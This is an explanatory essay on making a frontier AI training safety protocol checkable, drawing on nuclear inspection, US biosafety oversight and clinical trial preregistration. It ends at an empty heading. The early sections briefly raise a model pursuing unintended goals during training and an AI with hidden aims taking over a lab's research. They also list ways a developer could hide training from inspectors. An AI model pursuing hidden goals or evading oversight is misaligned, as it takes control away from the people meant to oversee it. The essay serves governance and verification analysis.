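# What a shared safety protocol for frontier AI training would need to contain to be checkable

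## What the protocol would govern and what makes a clause checkable

A shared safety protocol for frontier AI training is a written set of rules that several AI companies adopt before they train a new model and that governs the training from its start. Frontier models are at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, and the companies that train them are usually called labs. In July 2026, 1,171 lab employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Labs have also made joint pledges, including the White House Accord of 2026.

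The value of a pledge to a competitor or a government depends on whether anyone outside the lab can tell that the lab kept it. A clause is checkable when outsiders can establish from available evidence that the lab complied, without having to trust the lab's assurance.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

A current AI model is a large network of simple processing units. Its learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

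Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors in predicting text from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A training run includes both stages, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains had come mostly from bigger models and more data in the initial training. A protocol that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

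The lab's own staff then use the model before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this period at weeks or months. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Public release, if it happens, is the last stage.

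### Why the rules cannot wait for release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that testing frontier models before release is necessary but insufficient. Regulators test cars and toys before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. With frontier models, METR points out, thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse a model nobody outside the lab has heard of, and a model may pursue goals its makers did not intend while it is still in training. A lab can stop customers from misusing a released model by withdrawing it, but halting a training run does nothing about the weights already on the lab's machines. METR compares the case with research on dangerous pathogens, where security duties begin long before deployment.

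Later events support METR's argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed, and that the company had paused access. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the research environment and extended monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

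A rule that applies only at release might even make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that once an AI system with hidden aims has taken over AI research inside a lab, it will probably be too late to intervene at release, and that delaying release has the drawback of leaving a large gap between the models the lab has and the models the public knows about. This argument assumes very fast automated research, but even without that assumption, outsiders cannot respond to a model they do not know exists.

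### The scope of the protocol

Writers use "pre-training" both for the first stage of training and for the time before training begins. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) uses it in both senses. A "pre-training dataset" belongs to the stage, whereas a "pre-training 'heads-up'" is a warning to governments before the run. A lab that promised "pre-training disclosure" could mean either. From here on, "pretraining" means only the stage. Labs agree on the protocol before the run, and it covers the whole run, including any staff use of the model during it.

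Five elements recur in existing rules and proposals. An evaluation threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that triggers a duty such as stronger safeguards or a halt. Compute reporting means telling an outside body how much training compute a run will use or has used. Weight security covers the physical, digital and personnel measures that keep the weights from being copied. Incident disclosure requires a lab to tell others when something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its test environment. Third-party access lets outside assessors test the model or examine the records directly.

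### Six questions to put to a clause

Whether a clause on any of these is checkable depends on the answers to six questions.

1. What exactly does the lab claim?
2. How does anyone measure it?
3. Who holds the evidence?
4. Who else may see it?
5. How likely is a breach to come to light?
6. What follows if it does?

The invented clause "We will evaluate models appropriately" fails at the first question. A lab that ran one short test on the finished model and a lab that spent two months testing every intermediate version could both truthfully report compliance. No evidence could show a breach, so the remaining questions cannot be applied. Real pledges come close to this. Belfield recounts that at the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies undertook to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training". The stages are clear enough, but "as appropriate" leaves each company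 to decide what it must do at each of them.

A second invented clause reads: "By 1 March 2027, before reinforcement learning begins, assessor A will run version 3.2 of test T on the pretrained model and publish the score." This describes an event that either happens or does not. Because the clause names the version, the lab cannot switch to an easier edition. But the clause does not specify elicitation, meaning how hard the assessor tries to bring out the most the model can do, and a test run with little effort can give a dangerous model a low score. Assessor A holds the test records, and everyone sees the score.

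The answer to the fifth question depends on the kind of breach. If the date passes with no score, the breach is public the next day. But the lab could hand over a weaker model than the one it then trains, and A could hardly detect that from the test results alone, because the lab holds the weights. Catching this would require another way to link the tested model to the actual training run. The sixth question has no answer because the clause sets neither a score at which the lab must stop nor a penalty for missing the date.

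A clause could do well on all six and still be a poor rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a technical rule, such as a ceiling on training compute, may not achieve the policy aim of preventing harmful capabilities, even where inspectors can robustly verify compliance.

### Declared facts and undeclared activity

If assessor A publishes the score on time, that alone is enough to confirm a declared fact, that the lab submitted a model for testing as promised. Ruling out a second model in training somewhere else is much harder. An outsider would have to search every place where that model could be, and know that the list of places is complete.

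Nuclear inspection faced this difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and through the early 1990s it did so chiefly by auditing the material they declared. Richard Hooper, writing for the IAEA (2003), explained that this system gave reliable assurance that declarations were correct but had limited means of testing whether they were complete. Inspectors tacitly assumed that a state's first report left nothing out. In 1991, according to a U.S. Department of Energy chronology, the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq.

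The reform that followed shows how much more access and information inspectors need to look for undeclared activity. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an additional agreement that gave inspectors information on the whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, entry at short notice to every building on a nuclear site, data on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and environmental sampling away from declared locations. Analysts compare this with open sources and information from third parties. Cooperation still matters a great deal. South Africa opened itself to a long and difficult review that succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency could draw no conclusion about the completeness of the country's first report.

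Even with the wider powers, the IAEA often cannot conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It reported that during 2024 the additional agreement was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. It reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137, and for 61 it could vouch only for the declared material. A 2026 statement to the agency's board, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives these figures as 75 and 63.

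Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to AI and divide the inspector's work into four tasks. For declared activity, the inspector confirms that the developer did the computing it describes and that the resulting model has the required properties. The inspector also confirms that known data centres did no unreported work and that no hidden ones exist. A developer that cheats needs to evade only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so the system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check.

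That weakest point is likely to be hidden computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record digital fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. This would be strong evidence about a known site, but the method doesn't cover undeclared computing resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes some ways an operator could evade inspection, such as splitting a large run across several smaller, innocuous-looking data centres or blurring the difference between training a model and running one for users. As algorithms improve, an operator would also need to hide less hardware to train the same model.

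Belfield proposes that labs file the expected dates, training compute, data and capability of a run before it begins. These figures should be consistent with one another, since training inputs are related to results in known ways, and a mismatch gives outsiders a reason to ask questions. But even consistent figures cover only the runs a lab chooses to declare. For undeclared runs, the most usable tools at present are whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These need little new technology, as Baker and colleagues observe, but how well they work depends on how many people know of the breach and how loyal they are to the lab.

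### When cheating does not pay

An inspector does not have to catch every breach. It can be enough that a lab, weighing the odds beforehand, expects to do worse by cheating. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s under the name of inspection games, first with Cold War arms control in mind; *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists tax auditing and fare evasion among the later applications. In its simplest form the condition for deterrence is

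*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the penalty (how much worse off a cheat is when caught than when not caught), and *G* is the gain from getting away with it, compared with complying.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2, and detected cheating 1.0. The gain from undetected cheating is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and the penalty for being detected is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. Cheating is worse than complying once the chance of detection exceeds 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan chose these values for illustration, so 32 percent is not an estimate of what real labs would require, but the example shows that deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain.

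In Gan's model, however, detection counts only if it comes while the other country can still respond. At the 32 percent threshold, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Where a single breach could be catastrophic, the inspector needs a much higher chance of detection than deterrence alone requires. False alarms, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) treats alongside missed violations, also make deterrence harder, because if inspectors sometimes penalise honest labs, complying becomes less attractive relative to cheating.

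In a voluntary protocol, the penalty may be the bigger problem. Suppose exposure brings a lab little more than embarrassment, so that a caught cheat still ends up with 2.4, and Gan's other values stay the same. The penalty then falls to 0.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to almost 88 percent. If a caught cheat ends up with 2.5, the same as an honest lab, a lab has no reason to comply even when detection is certain.

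## Biosafety levels: rules for dangerous laboratories and how they are inspected

In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must first register with the federal government, which can end the work by cancelling the registration. AI labs that broke a voluntary protocol would face nothing comparable. But only part of the US biosafety system can be enforced this way, and the four biosafety levels, its best-known part, are mostly advice.

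### The four levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of working practices, safety equipment and building features for containing a dangerous organism. Each level keeps the measures of the one below and adds more. The US definitions are in CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. These are the main additions at each level:

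| Level | Typical organism | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing, no food or drink, safe disposal of waste | Coats and gloves | A door, a sink, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Training with pathogens, limited entry during work, warning signs | Biosafety cabinet for steps that may create splashes or airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, eyewash, access to a steriliser |
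| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Tightly controlled entry, medical monitoring of staff | Cabinet for all open work with infectious material, respirators where needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered air in and out, treatment of all liquid waste |

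A biosafety cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench with a fan and fine filters that keep contaminated air away from the worker.

Biologists choose a level by starting from an organism's risk group, which reflects how badly it harms people and whether treatment exists. In a classification reproduced by the University of Illinois, group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable, while group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment may be available. The level also depends on the work, because some procedures with an organism are riskier than others. For anthrax, CDC recommends BSL-3 for growing large quantities or concentrated cultures and BSL-2 for routine work with patients' specimens. The scientist in charge normally makes this assessment, and the institution's biosafety committee reviews it for research under NIH rules. Two competent laboratories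 could therefore put the same organism at different levels while both following the manual.

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives risk assessment even more weight. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* aims to balance safety measures against the risk of the work. Every laboratory meets a set of core requirements, and ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains that "heightened control" or "maximum containment" measures are added when a risk assessment calls for them. This probably fits the measures to the danger better than four fixed sets do, but it is harder to check. An inspector can see whether a room has BSL-3 features, but needs a second expert opinion to judge whether a laboratory was right to omit them.

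### Advice, funding conditions and law

The foreword to the US manual calls it an advisory document, "not intended to be a regulatory document", but acknowledges that some people use it as one. In keeping with this advisory status, the editors replaced "should" and "must" with declarative statements, according to Potts in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) described the wider US system as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, with no overarching federal law.

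Research funders fill part of the gap by attaching conditions to their money. NIH's current guidelines, first issued nearly 50 years ago, cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft replacement published in August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover laboratory research with all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. An institution that accepted any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever paid for it. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. They would still not apply to a company that takes no NIH money, but NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

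### The Select Agent Program

For a short list of organisms and toxins, the law imposes the duty regardless of who funds the work. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly, regulates everyone who possesses, uses or transfers these "select agents", which could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. They include the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and the poison ricin. The programme began in 2003, and at the end of 2024 it had 230 registered institutions, eight of them with BSL-4 laboratories.

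An institution applies with a form that lists the agents, the people who will have access to them, the planned work and the rooms. Inspectors visit to check this information before the programme issues a certificate, which the institution must normally renew at least every three years. The programme must also approve any changes. In 2024 it approved 960 amendments, of which 551 altered the description of work already under way. One of the seven new applications it approved that year dated from 2019, so approval can take years.

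Everyone who will handle the agents needs clearance from the FBI, which searches electronic records for grounds that bar a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction. Clearance lasts three years, and 8,902 people held it at the end of 2024. The FBI identified 18 people as barred that year. Four appealed, all unsuccessfully. A records search can show clearly whether someone's past bars them, but it reveals little about how carefully they work.

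Inspections may be announced or unannounced. Some cover the whole facility, such as those done at renewal, and others focus on the areas where inspectors think problems are most likely. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, fewer than one for each registered institution. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary* records 164 final inspection reports for 2025, 88 percent of them on time. A 43-day lapse in government funding limited the programme's work that year, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026).

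Between visits, laboratories must keep an inventory of their agents and obtain approval before each transfer. They must report as a loss any agent they cannot account for. Of the nine losses reported in 2024, one was later found, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. Even an accurate inventory can miss the theft of a living organism, because a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials. The weights of an AI model present the same difficulty, since copying them leaves the original in place.

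Laboratories must also report thefts and releases immediately. A release means that an agent has exposed a worker or escaped the primary containment barriers. A bite from an infected animal or a needle through a glove can count. The programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which caused illness, and no reports of thefts. There were 219 releases in 2019, according to a report to Congress quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*. The totals alone don't show whether the rise reflects more accidents or more honest reporting.

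Of those 273 reports, 190 came from institutions outside the register, which include hospital and diagnostic laboratories that may not know a sample contains a select agent until they test it. Unregistered institutions gave medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people after releases, compared with 69 at registered institutions.

When inspectors find serious problems, an institution can agree to a corrective action plan under close monitoring. If it declines, it normally has 30 days to fix them. The programme can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, or refer the case to investigators who can seek fines. It also notifies the FBI of possible crimes. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One institution entered a corrective action plan, the programme referred another to investigators over its inventory and records, and the FBI received 14 notifications.

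Most institutions may well obey the rules, as the programme infers from the small number of compliance problems. The programme also reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. But the compliance figures count only breaches that inspectors found or someone reported, so a system that overlooked many could produce equally low numbers.

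### Two anthrax failures

The CDC both regulates and runs laboratories, and one of the best-documented failures occurred in its own bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta. In June 2014, staff there tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a chemical treatment so that colleagues could study the remains under lighter precautions. They put some of the treated material on a growth plate, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent samples to BSL-2 laboratories. A week later, a scientist noticed growth on the plate. The agency said that about 75 employees might have come into contact with live bacteria, though none fell ill. Its internal review attributed the incident mainly to the lack of a written study plan reviewed and approved by senior staff.

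The following month, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported that oversight of high-containment laboratories was fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. By then the CDC had stopped shipping high-hazard biological material after a second incident involving bird flu.

The other, larger failure came to light in May 2015, when a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. Dugway irradiated its spores to kill them, then tested a small portion of each batch for survivors. When the Defense Department reviewed the site's remaining stock that summer, it found live spores in 17 of 33 batches. The department reported in July that live material had gone to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries,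 and later counts were higher.

In both cases the building worked, but staff wrongly declared the bacteria dead, and the material then left the strictest controls. Safety depended on a test for survivors, which ended too early in Atlanta and examined too little of each batch at Dugway. An inspector who confirmed that staff had done the test and recorded the result would have found nothing wrong. The first failure was discovered through a plate left in an incubator, and the second through a customer who had a physical sample. The current edition of the US manual has a new appendix on killing organisms and verifying that they are dead.

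### What an inspector can establish

A laboratory's application for registration states precisely which agents, people, rooms and work it covers. Inspectors can check much of this directly. They can watch smoke drift to see whether air flows into a BSL-3 room, read the test certificates for the filters, and compare a freezer's contents with the inventory. They are less able to tell whether a risk assessment was sound or whether a technician routinely wears a respirator. The laboratory holds most of the evidence about daily conduct, and much of it is forms that staff fill in themselves.

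Federal officials see far more of the evidence than the public does. The annual reports give totals without naming institutions. Judicial Watch, an advocacy group, had to file a freedom-of-information request to get the Federal Select Agent Program's report to Congress on 2020, *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021). Some laboratories voluntarily disclose more. Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* (2025) describes a yearly summary in which the University of Texas Medical Branch listed three possible exposures in 2024, including one in which a needle went through a worker's gloves. Competitors or foreign governments in an AI protocol would want at least this much detail, because they could not tell from aggregate figures whether a particular lab had complied.

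Some breaches are also more likely to be detected than others. The next inspection or test should reveal a faulty filter. Careless work may never be detected unless a colleague reports it, and the confidential hotlines for reporting concerns have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. Undeclared agents are the hardest to find. In July 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting* reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. That figure is a minimum for the number of unregistered holdings, because it excludes those that nobody has found.

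### Oversight outside the United States

A European Union directive defines the same four biosafety levels, and Canada calls them containment levels, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*. WHO has encouraged governments to write national codes of practice, but its manual does not bind them.

No international body certifies BSL-4 laboratories, though WHO teams periodically inspect the two laboratories, in Atlanta and Russia, that hold the last declared stocks of smallpox virus. That arrangement is specific to smallpox. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, has no inspectorate, so a government worried about a BSL-4 laboratory abroad must rely mainly on the host country's regulator or its own intelligence services. Biosafety therefore has no general international inspectorate that AI labs in different countries could copy.

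### The 2026 policy on dangerous research

The select agent list is easy to apply because an organism is either on it or not. But an experiment may give an unlisted organism dangerous new properties, for example by making it spread more easily. Biologists call this gain-of-function research, and US policy on it has changed repeatedly.

A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order giving its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline, Reason (2025) reported. It approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the administration released the text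 eight days later.

The new US policy bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, including making it more transmissible, undermining vaccines and reconstructing an extinct pathogen (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It replaces a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). According to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an independent board will take over reviews from the funding agencies, and violators can lose access to new federal life-science grants for five years. The policy will not cover private research unless Congress legislates.

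SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the rules' vague wording will make them harder to understand. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Huxiu reports that forty projects the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

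The criticism points to a trade-off between targeting the danger people worry about and giving outsiders something they can easily check. Two inspectors will agree on whether a freezer contains a listed virus, but they could disagree on whether an experiment might make a virus more transmissible, because that requires a forecast. Researchers must now assess such risks before they apply for a grant.

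### Knowing the hazard before work begins

This problem is more severe in AI training. A biological laboratory usually knows which organism it will handle and what disease it causes, so it can choose the level of containment before work begins. A lab that trains a frontier model chooses the data and the training compute in advance, but finds out what the model can do only by training and testing it, when the weights already exist. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels use a numbered scheme modeled on biosafety levels, but without the prior knowledge of the hazard that biosafety levels depend on.

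Biologists, too, sometimes don't know what they are handling. Diagnostic laboratories open samples without knowing what is in them, which helps to explain why unregistered institutions account for so many of the reported releases. Gain-of-function researchers create organisms whose properties they can only partly predict. Both kinds of work resemble frontier training more than ordinary work with a known pathogen does.

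Guidance reproduced in Florida State University's *BSL-4* initially assigns agents closely related to known BSL-4 organisms to that level. Work may move to a lower level once there are enough data to justify it. An AI protocol could adopt a similar rule. If one model had needed strict safeguards, the lab would apply them from the first day of training its successor and could relax them only on evidence. An outsider could check whether the safeguards were in place on that day without predicting how capable the new model would become. The rule would not help with the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, since no earlier model would have triggered the safeguards.

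## Clinical trials: a plan registered before the first patient

Like a lab that trains a new model, researchers who give a new drug to its first patients cannot be sure what it will do. Before the trial starts, they write down what they will measure, how they will judge the result and what would make them stop, in a document called the trial protocol. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, also enters the main points in a public register that dates every version, which is called preregistration.

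### What a trial protocol fixes

Most large drug trials are randomised, meaning a computer assigns patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison, often a placebo. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the protocol of such a trial should cover. The table applies six of them to an invented trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks.

| Element | What the protocol should state | Invented trial |
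|---|---|---|
| Question | Objectives for both benefits and harms | Does the drug prevent heart attacks better than a placebo? |
| Primary outcome | What researchers measure, how they summarise it, and when | Share of patients who have a heart attack within three years |
| Sample size | The number of patients and the assumptions behind it | 3,200 in each group, assuming that the drug cuts the share from 10 to 8 percent |
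| Analysis | Statistical method, who counts in which group, what happens to missing data | Compare the two shares, counting patients in their assigned group even if they stop taking the drug |
| Harms | How researchers define and look for them | Liver tests every three months, plus anything patients report |
| Stopping rules | Any early looks at the data, who sees them and who decides | A committee compares deaths every six months against a limit set beforehand |

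The sample size follows from the other choices. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when the drug does nothing, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the assumed effect if it is real. With shares of 10 and 8 percent, *n* is about 3,200. A reader who knows these assumptions can tell whether the trial was large enough.

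The primary outcome matters most because registering it limits the sponsor's freedom to choose a favorable outcome after seeing the results. Suppose the drug is useless and the company measures 14 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but it would still be far above 5 percent. Checking a single outcome repeatedly has a similar effect. If researchers check the data five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result passes the usual threshold, their risk of a false success rises from 5 to about 14 percent. Stopping rules therefore set a stricter threshold for early checks.

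Researchers can still change the plan. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the standard for running trials that drug regulators in many countries share. Researchers need an ethics board's approval before they depart from the protocol, except to remove an immediate hazard to patients or, where local rules allow, to make purely administrative changes. They should also describe and justify any departure from the statistical plan in the final report. An outsider can then tell which changes the researchers explained and which they did not disclose.

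### One drug trial from application to results

If the company runs its heart trial in the United States, it needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, because federal law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug application (IND)* (2026) describes the application for this exemption. The company submits its animal results, manufacturing details and the protocol for the first trial in people. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which bars the trial until the company has dealt with the agency's objections. Later trials under the same application, such as one with 6,400 patients, do not need a second wait, but the FDA must receive each protocol before the trial starts.

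An ethics board must also approve the protocol before any patient joins. The good clinical practice guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one independent of the institution. Only members independent of the sponsor and of the doctors running the trial should vote. The board reviews the trial at intervals that depend on the risk, and can withdraw its approval.

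The company then enters the trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register. The law allows up to 21 days after the first patient enrols to do this, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, but leading medical journals make registration before enrolment a condition of publication. The register keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see what the sponsor changed and when.

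While the trial runs, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so a data monitoring committee checks whether patients on the drug are dying faster. This small group of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results separated by treatment. Under the guideline, the sponsor may choose whether to have a committee, and the committee only recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Under the SPIRIT checklist, the protocol should at least make the arrangement visible by stating whether the committee is independent of the sponsor and who makes the final decision, or by explaining why there is no committee.

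A trial's monitoring board can overturn what nearly every doctor believes. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this, and in 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs. In the final report, 63 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of almost the same size.

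A doctor in the trial must also report each case of serious harm to the sponsor immediately. If the reaction is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, the sponsor must notify the FDA and the other doctors in the trial within 15 days. If such a reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days. The seven days start when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15 days start when the sponsor decides that the case qualifies. A sponsor that is slow to decide can therefore send a late warning without missing the 15-day deadline.

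FDA inspectors can visit the hospitals and compare patients' original records with the data that the sponsor submitted. Under the guideline, the protocol or another written agreement should guarantee inspectors direct access to those records. Inspectors visit only a sample of sites, often after the trial has ended. Sponsors also commission their own audits. To protect the independence and value of these audits, the guideline discourages regulators from routinely requesting the reports, but allows it when they suspect serious violations.

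Finally, the company must post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not the drug worked. The results are due one year after researchers take the final measurement of the primary outcome. The company can get a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the drug.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcome after seeing the data, fewer trials should report success from then on. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, tested this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published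 later, 2 (8 percent) did. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, patients on the treatment did significantly better on some other cardiovascular measure, which a less constrained author could have promoted. Kaplan and Irvin also checked several rival explanations for the fall. Tougher comparisons do not explain it, since 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo. A growing tendency to leave failures unpublished does not explain it either, because that would have made published results look better over time.

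Even so, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered any time before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. According to their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the register existed. The researchers on many of these trials probably chose their main outcomes without considering a public register.

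The later trials also had harder targets. Most of them counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, while in ten of the 17 early successes the primary outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or artery width. But this explains only part of the fall in the success rate. By a rough tally from the same tables, about half of the early trials that counted such events succeeded, compared with one of about twenty later ones. A shortage of effective new drugs or better routine care could also have contributed. Low success rates are not unusual in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120. The heart trials are consistent with registration working, but they are weak evidence of how much it achieves.

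### Outcomes changed without notice

Comparing researchers' plans with their published results gives more direct evidence. Outcome switching means dropping a planned outcome, adding a new one, or swapping a primary outcome for a secondary one. It misleads readers when researchers don't disclose it.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, the team found the last protocol or register entry dated before the trial began, listed its outcomes and searched the published report for each one. Each trial took one to seven hours to check. If the trial's authors had declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

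Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87 percent) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Authors correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial. The team published its working for every trial, and feedback exposed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

A discrepancy does not prove that anyone tried to deceive. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives or ask whether a change could harm patients, and some omissions may have been trivial. But they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a primary outcome discrepancy was 31 percent. Eight of those studies also examined the effect on the results and found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

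For anyone designing a safety protocol, the COMPare team's method may matter more than the percentages it found. The team caught the changes by comparing two documents, without access to hospitals, patients or raw data, and anyone who doubted a finding could repeat the comparison. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the start, but for the others the shorter register entry was enough.

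The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should declare changed outcomes, but editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report.

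### Late and missing results

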